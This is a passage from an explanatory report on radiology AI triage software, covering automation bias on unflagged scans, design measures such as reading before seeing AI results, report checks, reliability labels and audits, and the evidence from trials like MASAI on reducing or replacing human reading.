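No published study appears to have measured whether patients with an unflagged blockage waited longer for treatment, or had worse outcomes, than they would have without the software. The Houston trial included only people who had a thrombectomy, so its results would not include a patient who went untreated because the team took the lack of an alert to mean there was no blockage. The trial also excluded patients transferred from other hospitals, where a missing alert could do the most harm.

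Even among treated patients, treatment can be faster on average but slower for some. Suppose the 71% of patients with clots in the arteries Viz LVO covers were treated 20 minutes sooner, and the other 29% were treated 10 minutes later because their teams waited for an alert. The average saving would be about 11 minutes, almost exactly what the trial found. Nothing in the trial suggests this happened, and messaging may have helped patients without an alert too, but the published results can't rule it out.

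The size of any delay would depend on what the team did before. If a neurologist used to open every angiogram ten minutes after the scan, and now waits for an alert and then for a report at 30 minutes, a patient whose clot the software misses waits 20 minutes longer. By the same relation between delay and disability, about 5 in every 100 such patients would have more disability as a result. If the neurologist always waited for the report, the missing alert adds no delay. Karamchandani and colleagues counted 48 carotid and M1 blockages without an alert, but they didn't report whether or when those patients were treated.

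The Houston hospitals may already have some of the data needed to find out. They began sending scans to the program at the start of the trial, months before some of them switched on the alerts, so it may have stored results that nobody saw at the time. Researchers could compare treatment times for patients whose clots the program missed before the alerts were switched on with those for similar patients it missed afterward. They would need to include people who never had a thrombectomy, and with only four hospitals the numbers would be small.

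## Which designs help keep the human reading complete?

A maximum waiting time can limit how late a radiologist opens an unflagged scan, but it doesn't affect how carefully they read it. To help keep the reading complete, a hospital can change when radiologists see the AI's result, what the screen shows them, how they work through the images, or what the hospital checks afterwards.

Many of these measures take time. On the busiest shift in the six-minute example, 9.5 scans an hour leave the radiologist three spare minutes, or about 19 seconds a scan. If a measure adds more than that, the queue grows without limit. At 8 scans an hour, even 10 extra seconds a scan raises the average wait from 24 minutes to 28.5.

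| Measure | Extra reading time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist answers before seeing the AI's result | None to over a minute a scan | Tested on the AI's errors, with mixed results |
| AI checks the finished report | About 3 seconds per disagreement | Tested on radiologists' misses, not the AI's |
| No reassuring sign on unflagged scans | None | Tested on the AI's misses, but only with lay people |
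| Labels for scans not processed or diseases not covered | Only on the scans they single out | Proposed |
| Stated reliability of each AI result | Unknown | Tested on average accuracy |
| Heat maps | Unknown | Tested on wrong advice, not on unflagged scans |
| Deleting the AI's result from the patient's file | None | Tested on four of the AI's misses, no clear effect |
| Checklists | Perhaps 20 seconds a scan | Proposed |
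| Practice with planted AI errors | A few hours a year | Proposed |
| Blinded re-reading | A full reading per sampled scan | Measures misses, may not prevent them |

### Answering before the AI does

If radiologists record what they see before the software shows its result, a missing flag can't shorten their search. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this design in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight gave provisional answers first and could revise them after seeing the results.

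The vets who answered first agreed with the AI on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for the vets who saw its results from the start, mainly because they accepted fewer of its flags. The more important measure for unflagged scans is how often vets overlooked a finding that the AI had also overlooked. Among the findings on which experts usually agree, this happened 25% of the time for the vets who answered first and 27% for the others. With so few vets, the true difference could be more than ten percentage points in either direction.

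The eight vets revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. In 18 cases, a vet withdrew a finding that the AI had not flagged, or roughly 2% of the unflagged findings they had first reported. Because their final answers were nearly the same as unaided ones, the small gap between 25% and 27% suggests that seeing the AI from the start did little harm to the detection of missed findings. Detection fell far more among Taib and colleagues' mammogram readers.

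Readers who commit to their own findings before seeing the AI's may also ignore the AI when it is right. The eight vets added only 47 flagged findings they had initially left out, and when they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion.

The six breast radiologists in Pesapane and colleagues' study were much easier to sway than the vets. They adopted altered advice almost as often when they read the images before seeing the advice as when they saw the advice first. Because the advice was altered by only one category, a radiologist could perhaps accept it without seeing anything new in the image, whereas a vet who changed an answer had to say that a particular finding was present or absent.

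Even a radiologist who sticks to the original answer may become too sure of it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) studied trainees who reassessed mammograms with AI. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. This may mean that the AI reassured them without prompting another look.

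In the large MASAI screening trial, readers also looked at each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them, according to Conti and colleagues. Readers detected 244 cancers in the AI-supported group and 203 in the standard group, with no increase in false positives. But the AI's output also determined which mammograms got a second reader, and no readers saw the marks from the start, so the trial can't show what the reading order contributed.

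Answering first may add reading time, but how much is uncertain. It didn't slow the vets down noticeably, and both groups averaged a little over three minutes per X-ray. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of lung nodules on CT. Compared with unaided reading, reading took 78 seconds longer when the AI's results came after a first read and 11 seconds less when they were there from the start. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the second could be anywhere from eight minutes less to eight minutes more. A 78-second delay would be far too long for the busiest shift in the six-minute example. Most triage products would require only a quick yes or no about a single disease, which should take much less time.

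Triage software makes it harder to have radiologists read a scan before they see the software's result, because the scan's place in the queue can reveal that result before they open it. This would be easier at the hospitals in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study, where radiologists had usually opened the scan by the time an alert arrived. The software could hold its result until the radiologist had entered a provisional answer, though alerts for real embolisms would then arrive a little later.

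### Silent sorting and late checks

A hospital can also reorder the queue without telling radiologists which scans the software has flagged. The 2018 haemorrhage study in the review of brain-scan AI by Agarwal and colleagues used this design. For routine scans that the AI flagged, the median time to a report fell from 512 minutes to 19, although the radiologists didn't know the scans had been moved up. Much of the benefit of triage therefore doesn't depend on a visible flag. Radiologists who know about the system might still guess from the order which scans were flagged, and the design can't work for phone alerts to a stroke team, because the alert itself reveals the flag.

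After the radiologist finishes the report, the software can compare it with its own result and flag any disagreement. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, tested such a check on 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. One algorithm analysed the images, another analysed the reports, and the system listed 5,289 X-rays (21%) where the results seemed to differ. A radiologist employed by the software's maker reviewed the list and identified 47 relevant missed findings. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of them, including 25 lung nodules and 6 collapsed lungs.

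The first review took about 3 seconds per disagreement, or under five hours in total. That is only about eight minutes for each confirmed miss. But the reviewer dismissed about 150 disagreements for every confirmed miss, and nobody checked the dismissed ones. A person who rejects 99% of alerts at that speed may well reject a few correct ones, especially since real misses were so rare.

A more specific program with a narrower task leaves much less to review. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli* describes a similar check on 1,534 heart CTs. The check found 17 disagreements, 10 of which were emboli that the original reports had missed.

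This design avoids over-reliance on a missing flag because the radiologist finishes the report before seeing the AI's result. It can't catch a finding that both the radiologist and the AI miss, since their results don't disagree. Topff and colleagues ran their check long after the reports were finished. For a brain bleed, the check would have to run within minutes of the report, and the hospital would need someone available to respond.

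### What should an unflagged scan show?

Some products label unflagged scans as negative, such as with the words "no suspected hemorrhage" or the grey indicator in the hospitals studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues. Where a hospital can switch this label off, doing so adds no reading time, and Patterson and Kunar's experiments with lay people suggest that it might help. Nobody appears to have compared radiologists' performance with and without the label.

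A scan may have no flag because the software found nothing, but also because it failed to process the scan or doesn't cover the disease. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, proposes that software should say so when it can't handle an image. In the thousand-scan example, if processing fails on 50 random scans, about five of them show the disease. With a "not processed" label, a radiologist could spend two extra minutes on each of those 50 scans and find one more case for every 2.2 hours of extra reading, compared with one every 18 hours if they spent the same extra time on each of the other unflagged scans.

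Once radiologists know that failures are labeled, they can infer that any other unflagged scan had a negative result. A separate "nothing found" label would state that result directly and would probably be more persuasive. It seems better to label failures prominently, leave negatives unmarked, and list the diseases the software covers in the same place on every scan. Stroke teams would have to get the "not processed" label as a phone message. At the hospital where Kunst and colleagues found no AI result for 79 of 704 scans, the team would get about one such message for every nine scans.

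Showing a numerical score, which distinguishes a clearly normal scan from a borderline one, may not stop readers from relying on the flag. The vets in Fogliato and colleagues' study could see both. The AI flagged any finding that it scored at 60% or more. Vets who saw the results from the start reported 48% of findings with scores from 60% to 65%, but only 20% of those with scores from 55% to 59%. For the vets who answered first, the figures were 40% and 25%. The scores on either side of the threshold are nearly the same, so the flag itself must have made much of the difference. A missing flag may also have discouraged some vets from reporting a borderline finding, though the gap between 20% and 25% could be chance.

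Taib and colleagues suggest considering the harm from false negatives when choosing the threshold. A lower threshold leaves fewer diseased scans unflagged, but it causes more false alarms and lengthens the wait for the remaining unflagged scans.

### Reliability ratings and heat maps

Radiologists could rely on the AI more selectively if they knew which of its results to trust. At the RSNA conference that ended on 3 December 2026, Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues presented a system that sorts the AI's mammogram results into three zones. Hall (2026) explains in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* that one zone holds reliable positives and another reliable negatives. The third holds uncertain results, for which the system advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment.

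Readers found 95% of cancers with this system, 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% unaided. (The first figure is 93% in Hall's summary.) Specificity did not differ significantly. These are large gains, but the test set must have had a much higher share of cancers than ordinary screening does. Unaided readers were right only 66.4% of the time when they called a mammogram clear. In screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, even readers who miss 38% of cancers are right more than 99% of the time when they call a mammogram clear.

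Hall gives no separate result for cancers that the AI missed. How well the system protects those patients depends on which zone their scans fall into. Suppose that in the thousand-scan example, the system puts 200 of the 820 unflagged scans in the uncertain zone, including seven of the ten false negatives. A radiologist who spent two extra minutes on each uncertain scan would then find one more case for about every 6 hours of extra reading, instead of every 18. The other three patients would be worse off than with a plain missing flag, because the software would have marked its wrong answer as reliable.

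Some evidence suggests that an AI's confidence can separate its good results from its bad ones. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), Dutch researchers applied a strategy based on the AI's confidence to more than 40,000 past examinations, and it reduced radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the cancer detection rate. However, this strategy reduces human reading, and the result doesn't show whether a confidence rating makes radiologists read more carefully.

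Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, are supposed to let radiologists check its reasoning. In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, they roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed altered advice. The rate fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when the advice came first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. However, the session with heat maps always came last, so the radiologists had already seen the same 200 mammograms twice. The adjusted results also suggest a smaller effect. AuntMinnieEurope gives an odds ratio of 0.56 for the advice-first comparison, which corresponds to a fall from 36% to about 24%.

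AuntMinnieEurope nevertheless warns in its headline that AI can mislead radiologists and "make the error more persuasive". The phrase comes from Pesapane's remark about confident algorithms, and the experiment did not find that explanations had this effect. But in his article on training, Pesapane warns that a heat map can make a wrong assessment more convincing, and he advises radiologists to treat it only as a prompt to look again.

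The chest X-ray experiment with 220 physicians better supports that warning. It compared local explanations, which point to a specific area, with global ones, which describe more generally how the AI reaches its diagnoses. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones, according to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* When the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell sharply with either kind. They also accepted advice more often and more quickly when it came with a local explanation. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) says that physicians may rely too much on AI that gives local explanations.

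The two experiments don't really conflict, because one compared heat maps against no explanation and the other compared two kinds of explanation. A heat map can also expose a mistake if it highlights healthy tissue, or make the mistake more believable if it highlights something that looks slightly odd. Heat maps don't help much with an unflagged scan, because the software has found nothing suspicious to highlight, and a blank heat map could further reassure the radiologist.

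### Does it matter whether the AI's result is kept?

Bernstein and colleagues tested whether radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI when its result stays on record. They told the radiologists before one session that the software's maker deleted its results, and before two others that the results would stay in the patient's file. In the second of those two, the software also drew a box around anything it flagged as abnormal. According to the study's supplement, the experimenter reinforced the message that results were kept by reading each one aloud and sometimes adding that it was "in the patient's file".

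| | Missed cancers (4 X-rays the AI wrongly called normal) | False alarms (8 X-rays the AI wrongly called abnormal) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Telling radiologists that the AI's result would disappear reduced false alarms (p = 0.03). Missed cancers also fell, from 33.0% to 26.7%, but that drop could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Five radiologists each read four cancers that the AI had missed, which makes 20 readings per session, so the drop amounts to about one reading.

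The boxes had a clearer effect on misses (p = 0.04). This is odd because the software never drew a box on a cancer it had labeled normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on the abnormal X-rays, leaving more attention for the others. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read the same X-rays three times.

The rise in the miss rate from 2.7% to between 20% and 33% is probably somewhat exaggerated. The researchers paired wrong AI results with X-rays that the radiologists had read well unaided, so the unaided miss rate was bound to look low. This shouldn't affect the comparison between keeping and deleting the results.

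In practice, radiologists also have to consider lawsuits. AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) notes that how jurors view responsibility can depend on whether a radiologist read the images once or twice. Bernstein and colleagues' participants faced no legal risk, so keeping the AI result could have a stronger effect in a hospital than it did in their study.

Deleting the results would also make it impossible to investigate missed findings later. The thyroid review instead recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A hospital could then count how often a correct first decision became a wrong final one. It might keep these records in a quality database separate from patients' files, but nobody knows whether radiologists would find that as reassuring as deletion.

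### Checklists, practice and warnings

A checklist or structured report can require the radiologist to comment on every region of a scan, whether or not the software has flagged it. Conti and colleagues recommend standard reading workflows to reduce bias. No experiment appears to have tested whether a checklist helps radiologists find disease that an AI has missed.

The vets in Fogliato and colleagues' study filled in a checklist-like form with 33 findings, each set to "no" by default. A vet who never looked for a finding therefore gave the same answer as one who looked and found nothing. Report templates pre-filled with normal findings have the same weakness. A form that requires an active answer for each region is harder to complete without looking, although a hurried radiologist can still click through it.

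A list of ten regions adds 20 seconds a scan if each answer takes two seconds. That raises the average wait from 24 minutes to 34 at 8 scans an hour, and at 9.5 scans an hour the radiologist can't spare the extra 20 seconds. A department could use a shorter list, limited to urgent conditions that its software doesn't cover, or require the full list only for scans the software failed to process.

Training with deliberately wrong AI results would show radiologists what the software's misses look like. A hospital could assemble old scans that its software had not flagged, some of them with disease, and let radiologists compare their readings with the correct answers. Twenty scans at six minutes each would take two hours. This may work, because people in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulator noticed more failures when the automation's reliability varied. But a later review that Parasuraman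 co-wrote found that training didn't prevent automation bias, and radiologists may be vigilant only while they know they are practising.

Planting old scans in the ordinary queue would avoid that problem. Evans and colleagues' study of breast screening shows this is feasible, but each planted scan takes as long to read as a real one and delays the patients behind it.

Researchers also often recommend education and accountability. Thomas Dratsch ran an experiment that gave radiologists wrong BI-RADS categories. In AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), he suggests showing radiologists the software's confidence, teaching them how it reaches its results, and making sure they feel responsible for their own decisions. His experiment did not test these measures.

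General warnings take almost no time but may have little effect. They reduced people's reliance on the software in Kunar and Watson's work, but *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists that the AI's AUC was above 0.85, which implies that it makes mistakes, but the radiologists still followed its wrong results.

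The wording of an error rate could matter too. For the program in the thousand-scan example, "one diseased scan in ten gets no flag" and "one unflagged scan in 82 shows the disease" are both true, but the second makes careful checking sound less necessary. A warning that names what the software tends to miss, such as clots in the smaller brain arteries, helps the reader know where to look.

### Testing updates and re-reading clear scans

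Brady and colleagues advise hospitals to test software on their own patients before using it and to watch for changes in accuracy afterwards. To check updates, a hospital can keep a fixed set of scans, including some the old version missed, and run each new version on it before switching. Once experts have agreed on the right answers, repeating the test takes very little of the radiologists' time. The hospital should also count the scans each version fails to process.

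A fixed set of test scans can reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a small one. If a program finds 90 of 100 diseased scans, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 82% to 95%. Comparing two versions of the program on the same scans is more informative, because an expert can look at each scan on which the versions differ.

New equipment or techniques may also be a reason to repeat the test. The thyroid review describes an ultrasound experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. CT probably varies less between operators, but scanner settings and the timing of injected dye can still change the images the software receives.

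Testing the software doesn't show what radiologists do with its results. Pesapane suggests that radiologists write a one-line note whenever they disagree with the AI, so that after a year the department knows where the tool fails. Each note takes only seconds, but the record leaves out every case in which the radiologist and the AI agreed and were both wrong. Järlevi and colleagues' review of disputed scans in Stockholm left out the same kind of case.

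To find these shared misses, a hospital can have a blinded expert reread a random sample of unflagged scans that radiologists reported as clear. It should mix in some scans with known disease so that the expert doesn't expect every scan to be normal.

Suppose that 1% of these clear reports missed something. A sample of 300 scans will then contain three misses on average, and the chance that it contains none is

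0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. A hospital that finds no misses in 300 scans can therefore be fairly confident that its miss rate is below 1%, provided that the expert overlooks nothing. If the expert finds only 80% of the misses, the average falls to 2.4 and the chance of finding none rises to 9%.

The actual miss rate could easily be below 1% and still matter. If radiologists overlook half of the software's ten false negatives in the thousand-scan example, the rate is 5 in about 820, or 0.6%. A sample of 300 would then contain no misses 16% of the time.

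Re-reading 300 scans at six minutes each takes 30 hours. If 1% of them contain a miss, that is 10 hours per miss. Topff and colleagues used a program to check finished reports, which needed only about eight minutes per confirmed miss. But if a hospital used the same program to sort the queue and check the reports, the check would find none of the disease that the program had missed while sorting, whereas a different program would catch some of it.

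A sample of 300 is also too small to show whether the miss rate is rising. If the expert finds three misses, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, a hospital would have to re-read about 2,300 scans from before the change and another 2,300 from after it. Each set would take around 230 hours. Few departments could spare the time alone, but ten hospitals adopting the same software could each re-read 230 scans per period and combine the results. They would need to start before installing the software to have a baseline.

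Re-reading scans could also improve radiologists' reading if the hospital tells them what they missed. In the same AuntMinnie report, Pascal Baltzer of the Medical University of Vienna recommends continuous feedback alongside comparisons of radiologists' performance. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis of rare targets, feedback after every image was associated with a stronger tendency to answer "absent", perhaps because most of it confirmed that nothing was there. Feedback about misses alone might have the opposite effect, leading radiologists to search more carefully or merely to report more false alarms. A group of hospitals could test this by giving feedback about misses to half of their radiologists at first, but to detect a drop in the miss rate from 2% to 1%, they would again need about 2,300 re-read scans in each group.

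## Must a person read every unflagged scan in full?

Reading every unflagged scan in full takes time, and some hospital leaders would rather radiologists spent less of it on those scans. The chief executive of NYC Health + Hospitals, the biggest public hospital system in the US, told a conference that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI" if regulators permitted it, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026).

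People have proposed different ways to reduce human reading. A screening programme in which two radiologists read every scan could drop one of them. A radiologist could look more quickly at unflagged scans. Or a hospital could send out the AI's result as the report, with no human reading. The best evidence concerns dropping the second reader. Because one radiologist still reads every scan in that case, this evidence doesn't show whether AI can replace radiologists entirely.

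### Why read everything?

A haemorrhage program does not check for tumours, infections or fractures, so an unflagged scan may still show one. If nobody read the 820 unflagged scans in the thousand-scan example, 10 patients with the targeted disease and about 16 with another urgent condition would go undiagnosed, which is about one in every 32 unflagged scans. Reading all 820 takes 82 hours at six minutes each, so a radiologist who missed nothing would find one such patient about every three hours.

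Reporting a scan also involves more than spotting abnormalities. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal.

Someone must also be responsible for the report. The instructions for commercial radiology AI typically make the health professional who uses it responsible for every decision, and Nash and colleagues find it hard to see how that could work if no professional looked at the scan. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible and others the hospital, but the UK has no established framework for deciding who is.

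Radiologists also object that the AI's mistakes might go unnoticed. The Radiological Society of North America warned the FDA that AI can fail without any visible malfunction, and that warning applies even more strongly to scans that nobody reads. Hospitals often discover errors when a second radiologist disagrees with the first one's report, but if the AI wrote the report, there is no first radiologist to disagree with. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the AI has classified as normal.

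### Why read less?

Nash and colleagues put the UK's shortage of radiologists at 30%, rising to 40% by 2028, with an estimated 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. A full reading that comes a month late may help a patient with lung cancer less than an imperfect one on the same day.

Radiologists also miss findings, sometimes more than the AI does. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes a study of 1,529 patients in which an AI identified 99.1% of abnormal chest X-rays, while the radiologists' reports identified 72.3%. The gap was much smaller for critical abnormalities (99.8% against 93.5%), presumably because radiologists often leave out old or trivial findings. The AI achieved this sensitivity by being very cautious, clearing only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays.

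The NHS has seen a similar difference in breast screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* covers 115,973 mammograms. Google's program found 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader found 43.7%, but the program raised slightly more false alarms. Both percentages are low partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared long after the mammogram. When the researchers later ran the program at 12 sites, the mammograms differed enough from the earlier ones that they had to reset its threshold. A program that has outperformed radiologists on old scans can therefore still go wrong at a new hospital, and the problem would be harder to notice without human readings.

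Radiologists may also come to read unflagged scans as a formality. If they search these scans as poorly as Taib and colleagues' readers searched mammograms on which the AI had missed a cancer, they will find about four of the ten false negatives in the thousand-scan example, instead of the seven or so they would find without AI. The hospital would then pay for 82 hours of reading and get roughly half the protection it expected. This is a good reason not to assume that a radiologist who signs a report has searched the scan carefully. But radiologists in the US embolism records made about 15% of their diagnoses on unflagged scans, so they were not treating those readings as a formality.

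### One radiologist instead of two

The strongest evidence for reduced reading comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. Two radiologists also read any mammogram the software failed to process.

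The last row of the table comes from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). That row counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
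| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

In a trial of AI-supported mammography screening, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. The 12% reduction in interval cancers reported in the press release could easily be due to chance. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the trial's final paper, gives a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did.

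Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with standard reading. The size of this gain is uncertain because doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard-reading group. Randomisation should have given the groups about the same number, so the standard-reading group probably had some undiagnosed cancers. If the 65 extra cancers would eventually have caused harm, standard reading's true sensitivity was nearer 62%, and the AI's advantage was much larger. If they would never have caused symptoms, leaving them out lowers the AI group's sensitivity to about 77%, and more than half of the gain disappears. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

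Radiologists in the AI group of MASAI could see the risk scores in the reading queue and on the image monitor. Hernström and colleagues write that they hoped this would create a "beneficial bias", with readers raising fewer false alarms when cancer was unlikely and missing fewer cancers when it was likely. The same shift in threshold can make a radiologist dismiss a faint abnormality on an unflagged scan. The interval cancers suggest that the shift did not make the screening programme less effective overall. But every reader in the AI group saw the scores, so the trial can't show how many cancers the same readers would have found among low-risk mammograms if the scores had been hidden.

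Results can also improve overall while getting worse for some patients. Radiologists in the AI group found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 versus 40), a type that is often hard to see on a mammogram. These numbers are small, so the difference could be due to chance.

The radiologists also overruled the AI on most of the 655 mammograms it marked as extra-high risk. They had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only about 39%. If they had recalled all of them, many more healthy women would have been called back. Every mammogram in MASAI had at least one human reader, and Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the trial doesn't support replacing health professionals with AI. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already started using the method.

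### Mammograms and X-rays with no human reader

A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), tested a strategy that treated low-risk examinations as normal without any human reading and had two radiologists read the others with AI support. The researchers applied both this strategy and ordinary double reading to the same 31,301 women, so no woman's result depended on the AI alone.

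The AI strategy cut the radiologists' work by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. It also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, which exceeded the trial's limit. (Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that recalls stayed within the limit, but according to the trial's abstract they exceeded it.) Across the trial, this amounts to about 30 more cancers found and 220 more recalls. The increase in cancers found is a net figure, so the AI strategy may have missed some cancers in the examinations it cleared but found a larger number of others.

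*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a simulation on 30,724 past screening examinations from Norway, in which radiologists would read only those the AI rated high-risk. Human reading would fall by about 70%, and the programme would miss 2.7% of the cancers that its radiologists had found.

Chest X-rays are the other main type of scan that AI might report without a radiologist. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of AI that sorts normal X-rays from abnormal ones. They calculated an overall sensitivity of 97.8% and concluded that the technology is ready for clinical use. The counts from four of those studies are more mixed.

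| Where the X-rays came from | X-rays the AI cleared | Abnormal among those cleared | Share of all abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive checks in Russia | 315,491 | 1 in 1,090 | 0.1% |
| Visa screening in the United Arab Emirates | 936,252 | 1 in 1,250 | 3.8% |
| General population in India | 1,010,825 | 1 in 1,000 | 33% |
| A hospital in Singapore | 5,989 | 1 in 20 | 2.4% |

The Indian program missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet only one in 1,000 of those it cleared was abnormal, because abnormalities were very rare in the population it was used on. The Singapore program missed a far smaller share of abnormal X-rays, but one in 20 of those it cleared was abnormal, because its patients were ill enough to be in hospital. A hospital that sees only the rate of abnormalities among cleared X-rays could easily conclude that a program is good when the rate is low only because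 most of the people X-rayed are healthy.

The Russian result probably understates the share of abnormal X-rays that the AI missed. The review counts every X-ray that the AI didn't clear as a correctly identified abnormality, which would mean that 45% of people who came for a preventive check had one. Elsewhere, Vasilev and colleagues say the share is usually 1% to 20%. If 5% of those people had an abnormality, the AI missed about 1% of abnormal X-rays, or ten times the share in the table. Only two of the 11 studies tested the AI on X-rays as they arrived.

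A newer British study covered five NHS hospital sites for a year. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran the software silently, so radiologists wrote their reports without seeing its results. The software classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal, but the radiologists' reports differed in about 750 of these cases. After removing 412 labelling errors, experts found 31 clinically significant misses.

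Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05% of all the X-rays. The rate is 0.25%, or one in 400, among the X-rays the AI called normal, which are the only ones a hospital might leave unread. The experts examined only disagreements, so the 31 do not include any abnormality that the radiologist also missed. The researchers suggest giving X-rays that look normal a lower priority for reporting, which is more cautious than leaving them unread.

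The severity of mistakes matters as well as their number. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* describes a Danish study of 1,961 patients in which an AI could clear between a quarter and a half of the normal X-rays while missing fewer critical findings than the radiologists' reports did. But the AI's mistakes were on average more serious for the patient. Louis Lind Plesner, who led the study, thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's situation into account and the AI doesn't. He argues that an AI reporting alone should therefore miss fewer abnormalities than a radiologist, to keep care at the same standard.

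Removing normal X-rays would also change the radiologist's remaining work. Nash and colleagues worry that a day of only difficult cases would be more tiring, and that radiologists who rarely saw a normal X-ray might become less sure what one looks like. The change would be modest with the British software. Based on the published percentages, about 47% of all the X-rays were abnormal, compared with 57% of those the AI didn't clear. Research on rare targets suggests that seeing a higher share of abnormal X-rays would, if anything, lead radiologists to miss fewer abnormalities and raise more false alarms.

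### Why emergency scans are different

Breast screening is unusually well suited to reduced human reading. Radiologists are looking for one disease, fewer than one woman in 100 has it, and most of the women have no symptoms. A woman whose cancer is missed will usually have another mammogram within two years, which is often soon enough, though not always. Researchers can also use cancer registries to count the missed cancers later. European programmes normally have two people read each mammogram, so they can remove one reader and still have a person look at it.

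Usually only one specialist reads an emergency head CT before the hospital acts on the report. The patient's symptoms could have any of dozens of causes, some of which can kill within hours. Most triage programs check for one condition, so an unflagged head CT has usually been checked for far fewer problems than a chest X-ray that an AI has classified as normal. For chest X-rays, most programs in Vasilev and colleagues' review checked for between 9 and 75 kinds of abnormality.

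A program that covered nearly every urgent finding on a head CT would weaken this objection. It would still need a test like the Spanish trial, in which radiologists read every scan anyway and researchers count the findings the AI would have missed. Until then, the MASAI results don't justify skipping or shortening a hospital's only reading of an emergency scan.

### What the rules allow

In the US, triage software must not remove scans from the reading queue, but the FDA's rules apply more to the software's maker than to the radiologist. A radiologist who looks at an unflagged scan for only ten seconds breaks no FDA rule, but may have to defend that reading in a malpractice case.

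The US doesn't prohibit AI from diagnosing on its own. In 2018 the FDA authorised a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking the images. Sánchez reports that the program had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a trial of 900 people with diabetes. Like breast screening, it checks for one disease in people who mostly have no symptoms.

Nash and colleagues explain that in the UK a human operator must give final sign-off on every X-ray or CT report, so a report by AI alone is illegal. Data protection law also lets patients opt out of important decisions that a computer makes alone. EU device law is more permissive, and the company Oxipit has a European safety mark (CE mark) for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

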